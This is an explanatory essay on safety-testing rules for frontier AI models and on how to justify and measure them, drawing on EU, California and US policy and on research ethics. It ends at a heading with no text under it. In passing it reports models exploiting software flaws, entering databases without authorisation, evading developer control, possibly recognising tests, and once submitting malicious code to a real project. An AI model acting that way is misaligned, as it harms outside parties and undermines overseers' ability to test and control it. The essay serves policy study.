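# Justifying and checking safety-testing rules for AI models by their outcomes

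## What are safety-testing rules for AI models, and who makes them?

A safety-testing rule for AI models specifies which models must be tested, how to test them, or what must happen in response to the results. Some rules are laws enforced with fines, while others are promises that companies have made to a government or posted on their websites. Almost all of them concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer expert questions in biology and carry out long tasks on a computer, and only a small number of companies build them.

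Safety-testing rules respond to the worry that a model may be able to do something dangerous before anyone outside the company knows it. California's legislature named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among the risks when it passed its law on frontier models, SB 53 (State of California, 2025). Some of this is no longer hypothetical. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of that law for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) noted that models had already exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without authorisation.

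### What a test consists of

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. The tester usually gives the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses, as NPR explained in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). If the model is very good at hacking or biology, the developer might make it decline certain requests from the general public. If it lies or does things it wasn't assigned, the developer might disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. Testing then starts again on the repaired model. Red teaming is a more adversarial form of evaluation, which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines as dedicated people looking for vulnerabilities, limitations and opportunities for misuse.

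Companies run many evaluations themselves. An external evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR or SecureBio, is an organization outside the developer that tests its models or audits its safety practices. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures without testing the model. Readers can easily mistake a rule that requires an outside audit for one that requires outside testing.

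Even a careful evaluation provides limited evidence. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results reveal much beyond the specific settings tested.

### Three kinds of rule

Some rules require a test before a model goes into use. According to the law firm Kennedys, a company that signs the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must complete a full assessment of systemic risk, the EU's term for the dangers of the most advanced models, before it puts a model on the market. But a developer can use a model internally long before any customer sees it, and the model could evade oversight during that time. SB 53 therefore also covers internal use. It requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk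 from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes.

Other rules cover how much access and time the tester gets, how the developer isolates and monitors the model during the test, and how independent the tester is. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless evidence already shows the model to be comparably safe or the company cannot secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Testing that version is useful because a test of a model that refuses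 dangerous requests mostly measures the refusals, which a determined attacker may get around.

Evaluators have also written conduct rules for themselves. Several have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations and says they often need at least 20 business days. But NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, and that SecureBio disclosed it got four.

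A third kind of rule sets the consequences of a test result. Without such a rule, a company can run every test, publish the scores and release the model regardless of them. Under a US executive order of June 2026, a model that crosses a threshold of hacking ability on a classified benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then seeks access to it before the developer shares it with others. Developers also set such rules in their safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which test results trigger which precautions.

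### Rules with the force of law

The EU AI Act regulates companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model can qualify if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and mitigate its systemic risks, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Companies have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers only a year later. It can now demand documents, access models to evaluate them, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. The Commission's AI Office has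 mostly talked to companies, but it expects to use formal powers when those talks fall short, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

The Code of Practice turns these broad duties into specific steps. Signing is voluntary, but according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. Providers that don't sign must still meet the legal duties and show compliance some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

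Because of this halfway status, accounts differ on whether Europe requires outside testing. NPR reported that the Act recommends external evaluators without requiring them, but a company that has signed the Code has committed to using them, with the two exceptions above.

California took another route with SB 53. The state makes each large developer write its own rules and then holds the company to them. The law applies to developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must publish a framework describing, among other things:

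- how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses models against them
- which mitigations it applies on the basis of those assessments
- how it reviews the results before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- how it uses third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations

The frameworks must address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

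When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that breaks these rules, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can pursue.

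Before SB 53, a company's safety framework was only a promise. The legislature acknowledged that such frameworks were already standard practice among the major developers, but found that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The law makes the promise enforceable but sets few requirements for its content, and a vaguely worded framework would presumably be hard to violate. The law does not specify which tests a developer must run or which scores are too high, and a company may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

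Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check it. The approach is also partly meant to generate evidence for later policy, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual reports on incidents. An earlier version of the bill would have strengthened these checks by requiring independent audits from 2030, but its backers removed that requirement to meet opposition, according to a California Assembly analysis. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws, and the Illinois law includes safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

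### Rules that companies accept voluntarily

The US federal government has so far relied on developers' voluntary cooperation. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed as Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to build the classified benchmark of hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for early access to models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models cross the threshold. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence or permit. That same month, however, the Commerce Department forced the withdrawal of two Anthropic models, which is hard to reconcile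 with the voluntary label.

Outsiders know little more about how the framework works because its terms are secret. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, published a coalition letter in September asking the President to release them. The administration released 132 pages in response to a freedom-of-information request, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of substance blacked out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert could catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors and leaving the final decision with the agencies.

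The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is broader and looser than the order. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring list four layers of control. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems. An internal team makes sure the controls work, an independent external auditor assesses them, and an independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement. The standards are not legally binding, though CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the President called them "morally binding".

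The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

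Several governments also have testing institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These institutes mainly test models rather than make rules. They have worked largely by agreement with developers, whereas the EU's AI Office can now demand access to a model. Congress may change the US center's position. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, has a section on the center and further provisions on independent verification. Other countries often have little capacity to test models. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries and found most better prepared in institutions and organisation than in technical evaluation or verifying compliance.

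### One rule, defended two ways

An outcome is what happens to people and the world because of a rule, as opposed to whether anyone followed it. A process measure is a count of activity under the rule, such as tests run or reports filed. One example is the number of the six companies that hired an auditor, which will be easy to count in January. All six could have hired one without anyone having found a dangerous flaw.

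A principle-based justification for a safety-testing rule appeals to a duty or right that holds whatever the results in a given case. An outcome-based justification has to show that having the rule leads to better results than the alternatives.

The provision for government access of up to 30 days could be justified as a duty or by its expected results. The argument from duty might be that a company about to release a tool that can break into the computers of hospitals and banks owes the people who depend on those services an independent check first, even if this particular model turns out to be harmless. The argument from results would be that, over many releases, the access can be expected to prevent more damage than the delay causes, because the government can find the danger and help defenders prepare before attackers get the model.

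Only the bet gives much basis for choosing the number of days. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm. The duty requires a real examination, but choosing between 14, 30 and 90 days requires some estimate of what the extra days would catch. Disappointing evidence also affects the two versions differently. If the government examined every covered model for a year and found nothing, the duty would be unchanged. The bet would look worse, unless the prospect of an examination had made developers more careful beforehand, which is hard to observe.

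## Should a testing rule be justified by principle or by its consequences?

Ethicists who study experiments on people have argued over duties and results for about eighty years. *The Ethics of Clinical Research*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, identifies the central problem of research ethics as deciding when researchers may expose participants to a risk of harm for the benefit of others. AI testing raises a similar problem. A developer that tests a dangerous model to protect the public may endanger some members of the public, and a rule that holds back a harmless model deprives people of something they would have used.

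Most positions in the field give some weight to expected benefits and also put some ways of treating people off limits. They differ on which of the two is basic, and this affects what a rule permits in hard cases.

### Duties that good results cannot override

In 1946 and 1947 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried 23 people, 20 of them physicians, for murder and torture in experiments on concentration-camp inmates. Shuster (1997), in *Fifty Years Later*, describes how the defence appealed to results, arguing that the experiments with high altitude, cold and seawater were necessary to protect German airmen and soldiers, and that the good of the state came before the good of the individual. Andrew Ivy, an American physiologist who testified for the prosecution, replied that nothing could justify killing five people to save five hundred.

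The judges convicted 16 of the defendants and wrote ten principles for research, which became the Nuremberg Code. The first principle makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The subject must be free from force and deceit and must know the purpose and hazards of the experiment. The ninth lets the subject stop the experiment. Shuster regards these two principles as what was new in the Code. Older medical ethics had relied on the physician to look after a silent patient, whereas the Code gave subjects a way to protect themselves.

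Several of the other principles concern results. The preamble to *The Nuremberg Code* (1947) notes that defenders of human experiments appeal to the good of society. The second principle requires useful results that researchers could not get any other way, and the sixth limits the risk according to the humanitarian importance of the problem. An experiment therefore has to be worthwhile, but even a worthwhile experiment requires consent.

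Taken literally, the consent requirement rules out research on young children, people with severe dementia and many emergency patients. Excluding them has serious consequences. By one estimate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about 70 percent of the medicines children receive have never been tested in children. The Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association first adopted in 1964, lets a representative give permission instead. Its drafters may have traded a principle for better results. Or the principle may always have been respect for people, with consent only the way to respect adults who can give it. The two readings have different implications for a proposal to waive consent for capable adults, which might also bring medical benefits but would, on the second reading, fail to respect them.

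People who agreed on a principle could still disagree about a case. Defence lawyers at Nuremberg pointed to American malaria experiments on prisoners. Werner Leibbrand, a German psychiatrist testifying for the prosecution, said that prisoners could not be volunteers and that the American work was wrong too. Ivy thought it was fully justified, because prisoners in a democracy could refuse without punishment. Their dispute was partly factual, and evidence of what happened to prisoners who refused could have narrowed it.

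The United States wrote its own principles after the Tuskegee scandal. In 1972 the public learned of a study, begun 40 years earlier, in which researchers followed untreated syphilis in poor Black men and kept effective treatment from them. The outcry led to a national commission, which produced the Belmont Report in 1979. The full text is in HHS's *Read the Belmont Report*, a page of the US Department of Health and Human Services. It sets out three principles:

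- Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. Researchers meet it mainly through informed consent.
- Beneficence is a duty to avoid harm, and to maximise possible benefits while minimising possible harms. It leads to a systematic assessment of risks and benefits.
- Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains. The commission recalled that poor ward patients once served as the subjects while private patients received most of the improved care.

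The principle of beneficence itself requires weighing consequences. The commission gave special weight to the subject's own interests, but said that benefits to others could sometimes be enough on their own to justify a risk, as long as researchers protected the subject's rights. It also ruled out brutal or inhumane treatment altogether.

The commission did not rank its principles and admitted that they could not settle every case. One example was research that poses more than minimal risk to children and does not help them directly, since beneficence both forbids harming these children and favours helping future ones. Patton (2025), in *We need a Belmont report for AI*, wants the United States to write an equivalent for AI with legal force, and argues that the Belmont model can win broad support because it also came out of a divided time, like the present. An AI version would presumably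 have the same limits. It could set out what a review committee should consider, but two committees could apply it faithfully and reach different decisions.

Philosophers use Robert Nozick's term "side constraint" for a limit on how a person may pursue any goal, which is not itself a goal to be weighed against others. Suppose a researcher could stop two colleagues from each abusing a participant by abusing one participant herself. If her aim were to minimise abuse, she would do it. A side constraint against abusing people forbids it, even though more abuse will follow. Defenders accept this because they think each person has a claim not to be used as a tool for other people's good. Many of them make an exception for catastrophes, and then have to say how large a catastrophe must be.

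Side constraints limit what a researcher may do, but they do not explain why a government should stop other people from breaking them. Someone who uses them to defend a testing law needs a further premise, for example that the state has a duty to protect its residents' rights.

### Consent and risk limits as good policy

Utilitarians judge actions and institutions by the total well-being they produce. They can defend most of the core rules of research ethics, although textbooks often present the field as a rebuke to their view. People who fear that doctors might sacrifice them stay away from studies, ignore medical advice and refuse vaccines, so the public trust gained by protecting participants outweighs the burdens of protecting them. Consent also tends to be good for the person who gives it because, as John Stuart Mill argued, individuals usually know and care most about their own lives.

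The utilitarian argument explains some existing practices better than an appeal to autonomy does. Review committees will not let a well-informed adult join a study that would predictably kill him, however freely he agrees. That refusal is hard to explain if the principle is to respect people's choices. A utilitarian can explain it by the trust that such a death would destroy and the chance that the volunteer has misjudged the danger.

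Utilitarians also count people who are overlooked when the focus is on the individual participant. Suppose one study exposes 100 volunteers to a 1 percent chance of serious injury and another exposes 30,000 volunteers to a 0.1 percent chance. Each volunteer is safer in the larger study, but about 30 people will be seriously injured in it, compared with about one in the smaller study. Utilitarians would also count patients who wait longer for a treatment because review is slow, even though nobody can identify them.

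The argument's weakness is that its conclusions depend on facts that could have been different. Concern for public trust gives people little protection when an abuse stays hidden, and the Tuskegee study went on for decades before the public heard of it. A utilitarian can still condemn that study for the men's suffering. But if a secret wrong brought a large benefit, the victim's protection would depend on someone's estimate of the chance of discovery, and defenders of side constraints think nobody's safety should depend on that.

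Rule consequentialism also starts from results but is meant to give more stable protection. An act consequentialist chooses, each time, the action with the best expected results. A rule consequentialist follows the rules that would have the best results if people generally followed them. A researcher applying such a rule therefore does not reconsider, with each volunteer, whether following it would have the best results.

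A calculation with invented numbers shows why she might do better that way. Suppose testers break a safety rule only when they feel 99 percent sure that doing so is safe. Each safe exception gains 1 unit and each unsafe one loses 20. By the testers' own estimate, an exception is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.79 units. But if people who feel 99 percent sure are right only 90 percent of the time, the true value is 0.90 × 1 − 0.10 × 20 = −1.1 units. The exceptions then do harm on average, even though every tester has reasoned correctly from a sincere belief. Here, exceptions do more good than harm only if testers are right more than about 95 percent of the time. The case for a rigid rule therefore depends on evidence about how well people judge and how much worse a mistake is than a missed gain.

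Firm rules are also quicker to apply, and outsiders can more easily check whether anyone broke them. Critics have long objected that it is rule worship to keep a rule when you know that breaking it would do more good. Writing an exception for such cases would turn the rule back into case-by-case calculation. The best answer is probably that nobody can write an exception for people who really know without also covering people who only think they know.

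### Miller and Brody, and their critics

Randomised trials are hard to reconcile with a physician's duty to give each patient the best care, because chance decides who gets which treatment. In 1987 the ethicist Benjamin Freedman addressed this problem with the principle of clinical equipoise. He argued that a trial is acceptable as long as the expert community is genuinely uncertain which treatment is better, because then no participant gets care that experts know to be inferior.

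Miller and Brody (2007), in *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics*, reject this. A doctor who chose a patient's drug by tossing a coin would not be practising medicine, they argue, so research must be a different activity with its own ethics. They also argue that equipoise is applied inconsistently. Suppose two studies each leave people with depression untreated for six weeks, one to scan their brains and the other to compare a new drug with a placebo. The risk of worsening symptoms is the same in both, but defenders of equipoise would forbid the placebo trial, because effective drugs already exist, and might allow the scanning study.

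On one account, a basic feature of research ethics is "utilitarian or consequentialist", because the eventual gain in health for the wider population justifies what researchers do to a few people now. Norms against exploitation act as side constraints on the pursuit of that gain. A study that is badly designed or has no scientific or social value is wrong even if everyone agrees to take part, but even great value does not justify exploiting anyone.

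This drew published criticism. Lynn Jansen thought that taking non-exploitation seriously could lead as far as a compulsory draft of research subjects, and Miller and Brody answer her article at length. Paul Miller and Charles Weijer, who is a leading defender of equipoise, found the positive account deficient in several respects.

The criticism most relevant to testing rules comes from the philosopher Alex John London. In *For the Common Good*, London (2022) agrees that research should serve society but denies that this makes it utilitarian. Utilitarianism holds that results determine what is right, that only people's well-being matters in a result, and that a result's value is the sum of everyone's well-being. Someone can want research to benefit society and still refuse to let many small gains outweigh a grave loss to one person. London also doubts that Miller and Brody's constraints rule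 out much. Any utilitarian would want a study to have social value and a valid design, and consent limits who takes a risk but not how large the risk may be. Reviewers must then weigh a participant's sacrifice against the value of the knowledge, with no method for measuring that value.

Steel (2026), in *When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?*, has since proposed that a review committee divide the total expected health risks to participants by the expected health benefits to everyone else, and require a result below one. Steel tries this on a proposal from early in the Covid-19 pandemic to deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccines. Exposing 36 young volunteers to a 0.0025 percent chance of death each gives 0.0009 expected deaths. The World Health Organization estimated 15 million excess deaths in the pandemic's first two years. The study would pass if it had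 even a one in 300 million chance of cutting that number by 2 percent.

Even if the benefits had to exceed the risks fifty times over, the study would need only a one in 30 million chance of cutting deaths by 10 percent. Steel accepts that almost any valid study of a widespread disease will pass, but does not think this makes the method objectionably utilitarian, because a separate ceiling limits the risk to each participant however large the benefits. The ceiling then provides most of the protection, and Steel grants that nobody has a clear theory of where to set it.

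London's own account starts from interests that everyone shares, above all the interest in being able to form and pursue a plan for one's life. When experts disagree about how to protect those interests, society has a duty to do the research needed to find out. London's example is the UK's RECOVERY trial, which produced evidence about Covid-19 treatments that hospitals around the world then used. The same interests require researchers to treat participants as free and equal, which means taking no unnecessary risks, giving participants' basic interests the same concern as those of the people the research serves, and keeping the remaining risks in line with what society accepts elsewhere. Applied to AI, London's argument would make it a duty both to test models and to study whether the tests help. Results matter a great deal in this account, but people may pursue them only in ways that treat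 everyone as equals.

### Can people be trusted to judge their own exceptions?

One popular defence of firm principles in AI safety appeals to their consequences. A company deciding whether to run a risky test is judging its own product, often while racing competitors, and its staff may be mistaken, biased or misled without noticing. A principle such as refusing to impose serious risks on others without overwhelming evidence of benefit still protects people when the staff are wrong.

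It is hard to say how overwhelming the evidence should be. Requiring benefits to be ten times the risks would allow for modest errors. But Steel's arithmetic suggests that a multiplier does little once an estimate includes a small chance of averting a catastrophe, because the same biased person estimates that chance. Having someone else check the estimate is a more direct remedy. London lists a check on self-serving assessments as one benefit of reviewing studies before they begin. In the United States, institutional review boards (IRBs), committees that must approve research on human participants in advance, are responsible for this check, though whether they do it well is an empirical question.

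Scott Alexander accepts much of this reasoning in *What Deontological Bars?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, but has trouble saying which principles it supports. A deontological bar is a firm rule that people keep even when they are otherwise trying to bring about the best results. Alexander's example is the rule against assassinating elected leaders. A would-be assassin is probably wrong about the consequences. Even a brilliant forecaster who is right should hold back, because far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than are, and the only stable arrangement is for everyone who thinks so to refrain.

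This is hard to extend to other rules. If people should act as though everyone would follow their example, Ukraine should abolish its army. Alexander therefore considers a narrower version, that nobody should be the first to break a norm that is working. But people eager to break a norm will always find some sign that it has already failed. The narrower version would also allow spreading mild misinformation, which is already common online, yet Alexander thinks it would be wrong to do so on the blog, even for a good cause.

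Alexander's best attempt at a rule is to avoid anything that would be bad if everyone did it, unless opponents are already breaking the norm and keeping it means losing to them. It is unclear how much someone must lose to justify breaking the norm. A blogger who loses 10 percent of potential subscribers to less honest rivals probably has no excuse for dishonesty, but Alexander cannot say what percentage would be enough. The rule also does not clearly forbid taking a job as a concentration-camp guard in order to be slightly less brutal than the next applicant.

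An AI developer could use each of these loopholes. It could say that the norm has broken down because rivals already test carelessly, or that a month's delay is a large enough loss to excuse it from the norm. This doesn't refute the claim that people misjudge their own exceptions, but a principle is open to the same bias when the person it binds also interprets it. A legal rule is better because it binds competitors at the same time and someone else decides on exceptions, although it may not bind foreign competitors.

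### Applying each view to one rule

A testing rule might forbid running a frontier model with its safeguards off while it has live internet access. Testers who want to see past a model's refusals may also want the live internet, because it can bring out behaviour that a simulated network does not. But the model could attack or deceive strangers, and one such test in July 2026 ended with a model submitting malicious code to a real software project. The usual alternative is a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

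The ban is easy to defend under the Nuremberg Code if those strangers count as subjects, because nobody has asked for their consent or told them the hazards, and they cannot stop the test. Whether they count depends on the test's design. If the testers want to see whether the model can talk a real person into something, that person is a subject without knowing it, and a side constraint against using people forbids the test whatever it would reveal. But if the model is working on some other task and might affect a stranger's server, the testers are imposing a risk on the stranger, as drivers do on pedestrians, rather than using them. Most people who believe in side constraints permit small risks taken with care, so on this ground they would support the ban only above some level of danger.

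A committee working from the Belmont principles would first ask whether the testers need the live internet, because the commission wanted risks reduced to those the research requires. It would reject the live test if a sandbox could answer the question. Otherwise, it would consider who bears the risk. The volunteers who maintain free software are not obviously the people who gain from a faster model release, so the principle of justice would count against placing the burden on them.

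An act consequentialist would reject a general ban and compare the expected damage from each test with what it would reveal. She might approve a closely watched run with a short list of permitted websites. Steel's ratio also strongly favors allowing tests. If a test has a one in a million chance of preventing a disaster that would kill 100,000 people, its expected benefit is 0.1 lives saved, so it would fail only if it carried more than 0.1 expected deaths. Steel designed the method for medical studies of informed volunteers, with a ceiling on each participant's risk. That ceiling would rarely stop an internet test, because the risk is spread thinly over millions of people, none of whom volunteered.

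A rule consequentialist would compare an outright ban, a ban with exceptions that an independent body approves, and a policy of letting testers decide. A ban would guard against overconfident testers and the serious harm a single escape could do, but it would sacrifice realistic results. Independent approval looks like a reasonable compromise, because it keeps some of the realistic tests and takes the decision away from the people who want to run them. Miller and Brody's framework would probably support a similar policy, except that no approval could justify exploiting people who had no chance to refuse.

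London's approach would compare the risk with risks that society accepts elsewhere. A natural comparison is with security professionals who break into live systems to find weaknesses, and who ordinarily need the owner's permission. By that standard, testers may let a model attack a server only if its owner has agreed.

The views would all reject a live test when a sandbox would work as well, and all could accept a test confined to systems whose owners have consented. They disagree about a live test that puts strangers at risk but is the only way to learn something important. An act consequentialist would run it if its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms, while a rule consequentialist would refer it to the approving body. Someone with a strict side constraint would refuse if the test uses people as a means, and would otherwise consider how large the risk is.

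Different evidence could move each of them:

| View | Evidence that would weaken support for the ban | Evidence that would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Side constraints | Testers can keep the model on systems whose owners have agreed | Useful results depend on deceiving real people |
| Belmont principles | Sandbox results mislead testers about behaviour on the live internet | Sandboxes predict that behaviour well |
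| Act consequentialism | Live tests often reveal dangers that developers then fix | Live tests reveal little, or cause costly damage |
| Rule consequentialism | Testers who call a run safe are nearly always right | Confident testers are often wrong |
| London's common good | The risk to strangers is no greater than that from accepted security work | The harm falls mainly on people who get little protection in return |

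Someone who treats the side constraint as absolute would not change their mind for any number of lives saved. But every view in the table depends on some facts, and several depend on how well a sandbox reproduces the live internet, which testers could investigate without settling the philosophical disagreement.

### What outcomes cannot settle

Anyone who measures outcomes must first decide what counts as a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which researchers used DNA samples from members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona to study the tribe's origins. They concluded that its early members had migrated from Asia, which contradicted the members' belief that the tribe originated in the Grand Canyon. Nobody was physically injured, and no further measurement would show whether learning this harmed the members. Similarly, if an AI test deceived a stranger without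 his consent but caused him no loss, one evaluator would record no harm and another would record the deception.

Anyone counting consequences must also decide which people to include. Steel observes that studies look better as the population grows, because the number of beneficiaries rises while the number of participants stays the same. If trillions of people lived in the future, even trials with a tiny chance of success could be justified. Likewise, if future generations count fully, a tiny reduction in the chance of a permanent AI disaster can outweigh almost any burden that a testing rule imposes on people alive today. A government that puts its present citizens first could accept the same evidence and reject the rule.

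Even if everyone agreed on which harms and which people to count, adding up the harms would not show who should bear them. Suppose two testing rules each lead to one expected death a year, but under one the risk falls on paid testers who understand it, and under the other it falls on strangers. The totals are equal, but few people would accept that the rules are equally good.

London looks for a fair level of risk in activities that society already permits, such as volunteer firefighting, but excludes extreme sports because people enjoy them. Steel objects that an accepted activity shows only that its level of risk is permissible. Firefighting could become somewhat more dangerous without becoming wrong, so its current danger is not the limit. He also thinks that excusing risks because people enjoy them has odd results, since it could allow someone to leap off a cliff for fun but not to bring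 lifesaving care to a person stranded at the bottom. London and Steel could agree on the accident figures for every activity they mention and still disagree about the limit.

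## How can anyone tell whether a testing rule worked?

Anyone who defends a testing rule by its results eventually has to show those results. According to the OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness*, "any new rule is an experiment", but fewer than half of OECD member countries build benchmarks and performance indicators into their rules. Without these measures, officials have to work out afterwards what the rule was for and what counts as success.

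An evaluation of a rule goes roughly in this order:

1. Name the outcome that the rule is meant to improve.
2. Separate it from activity under the rule and from stand-ins that are easier to measure.
3. Estimate what would have happened without the rule.
4. Count the costs, including what people lost when the rule kept something harmless from them. Having no rule also has costs.
5. Decide whether to keep the rule, change it or drop it.

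The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation (QPIE)* distinguishes process evaluation, which checks whether people carried out a policy as intended, from impact evaluation, which measures what changed and how much of the change the policy caused. An economic evaluation then compares benefits with costs. People can carry out a testing rule as intended even though it has little effect and its costs exceed its benefits.

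### Naming the outcome

For a rule about hacking tests, the outcome might be the money that US hospitals and utilities lose each year to attacks that used a frontier model. That is specific enough to measure in principle, but victims often don't know how the attacker worked, and the worst attacks may be too rare for a count to be useful.

Evaluators tend to use a surrogate outcome, a measurable stand-in for the outcome that matters. Common surrogates are a model's score on a hacking test and the number of dangerous flaws a developer fixed before release. Medicine has long experience with surrogates, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) borrows a condition from it: a surrogate supports a claim about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population of interest. A model that refuses more harmful requests on a test may have become safer, or it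 may have learned to recognise the test's phrasing.

Kaur compared the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks could still resemble what attackers type. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

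A surrogate can also mislead because somebody is paid to make it look good. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied factories in Gujarat, India, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers sent independent technicians to take the same readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In 29 percent of audits, the auditor had falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, often just below it. The going price for an audit was often less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors had probably not taken them. A regulator who relied on the number of clean audit reports would have badly underestimated the pollution.

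Under the White House accord, AI companies also choose and hire their own auditors. A check like the one in Gujarat would have a second tester repeat a random sample of each auditor's work.

### Comparing over time and between places

A rule's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the rule (the counterfactual). Suppose a country suffers 40 serious AI-enabled attacks in the year before a rule and 60 in the year after. If there would have been 90 without the rule, it prevented 30 attacks, but if there would have been 50, it caused 10 more. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so evaluators have to estimate it from some comparison.

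The easiest comparison is between incidents before and after the rule. The UK guidance usually gives before-and-after studies the lowest confidence, except in the rare cases where the policy is the only plausible explanation for the change, which is never true in AI. From one year to the next, models become more capable, more people use them for more things, and companies and journalists get better at noticing incidents. All of these can raise the number of recorded incidents and make a useful rule look useless. Defenders also use the new models to find and fix flaws, and a bad rule could get credit for that. A long series of measurements before and after the rule would help an evaluator look for a break in the trend, but this method needs a fairly steady trend, which AI has not had.

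A better method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in incidents where the rule applies with the change where it doesn't. If incidents rise from 100 to 120 in a region with the rule and from 100 to 150 in a region without it, the estimated effect is 30 fewer incidents. This works only if incidents in the two regions would have followed parallel trends without the rule, and the best evidence for that is that they did so for years beforehand.

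Comparing incidents in places with and without a rule has a serious problem, because AI companies sell much the same models everywhere. If the EU's Code of Practice leads a developer to fix a model, Americans will probably get the fixed version too. Incidents then fall in both places, and the measured effect is close to zero even though the rule worked. The comparison can also overstate a rule's effect. If a company responds to a rule by keeping a model out of Europe, Europe will have fewer incidents with that model because nobody there is using it, and a careless evaluator would count this as a gain in safety when Europeans had lost a useful product.

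Staggered introduction is meant to avoid these problems by starting a rule at different times for different companies, ideally in an order set by lottery. Companies still waiting serve as the comparison group. So far, AI rules have mostly applied to all companies at once. The EU's duties for new general-purpose models began on a single date, and the accord's deadlines are the same for all six signatories. The UK guidance lists simultaneous launches as an obstacle to evaluation, along with policies that consolidate existing good practice. California's SB 53 is such a policy, since the large developers had already published safety frameworks before it passed.

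Even a real phase-in would have weaknesses. Companies due to start in a year would begin preparing at once, so they would no longer show what happens without the rule. The second group's models would also be more capable than the first group's had been.

Some rules have a cut-off that evaluators can also use to make a comparison. SB 53 puts heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so an evaluator could compare companies just above the line with companies just below it. This would be a strong design if hundreds of firms were near the line, but only a few companies build frontier models.

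### Randomising the audits

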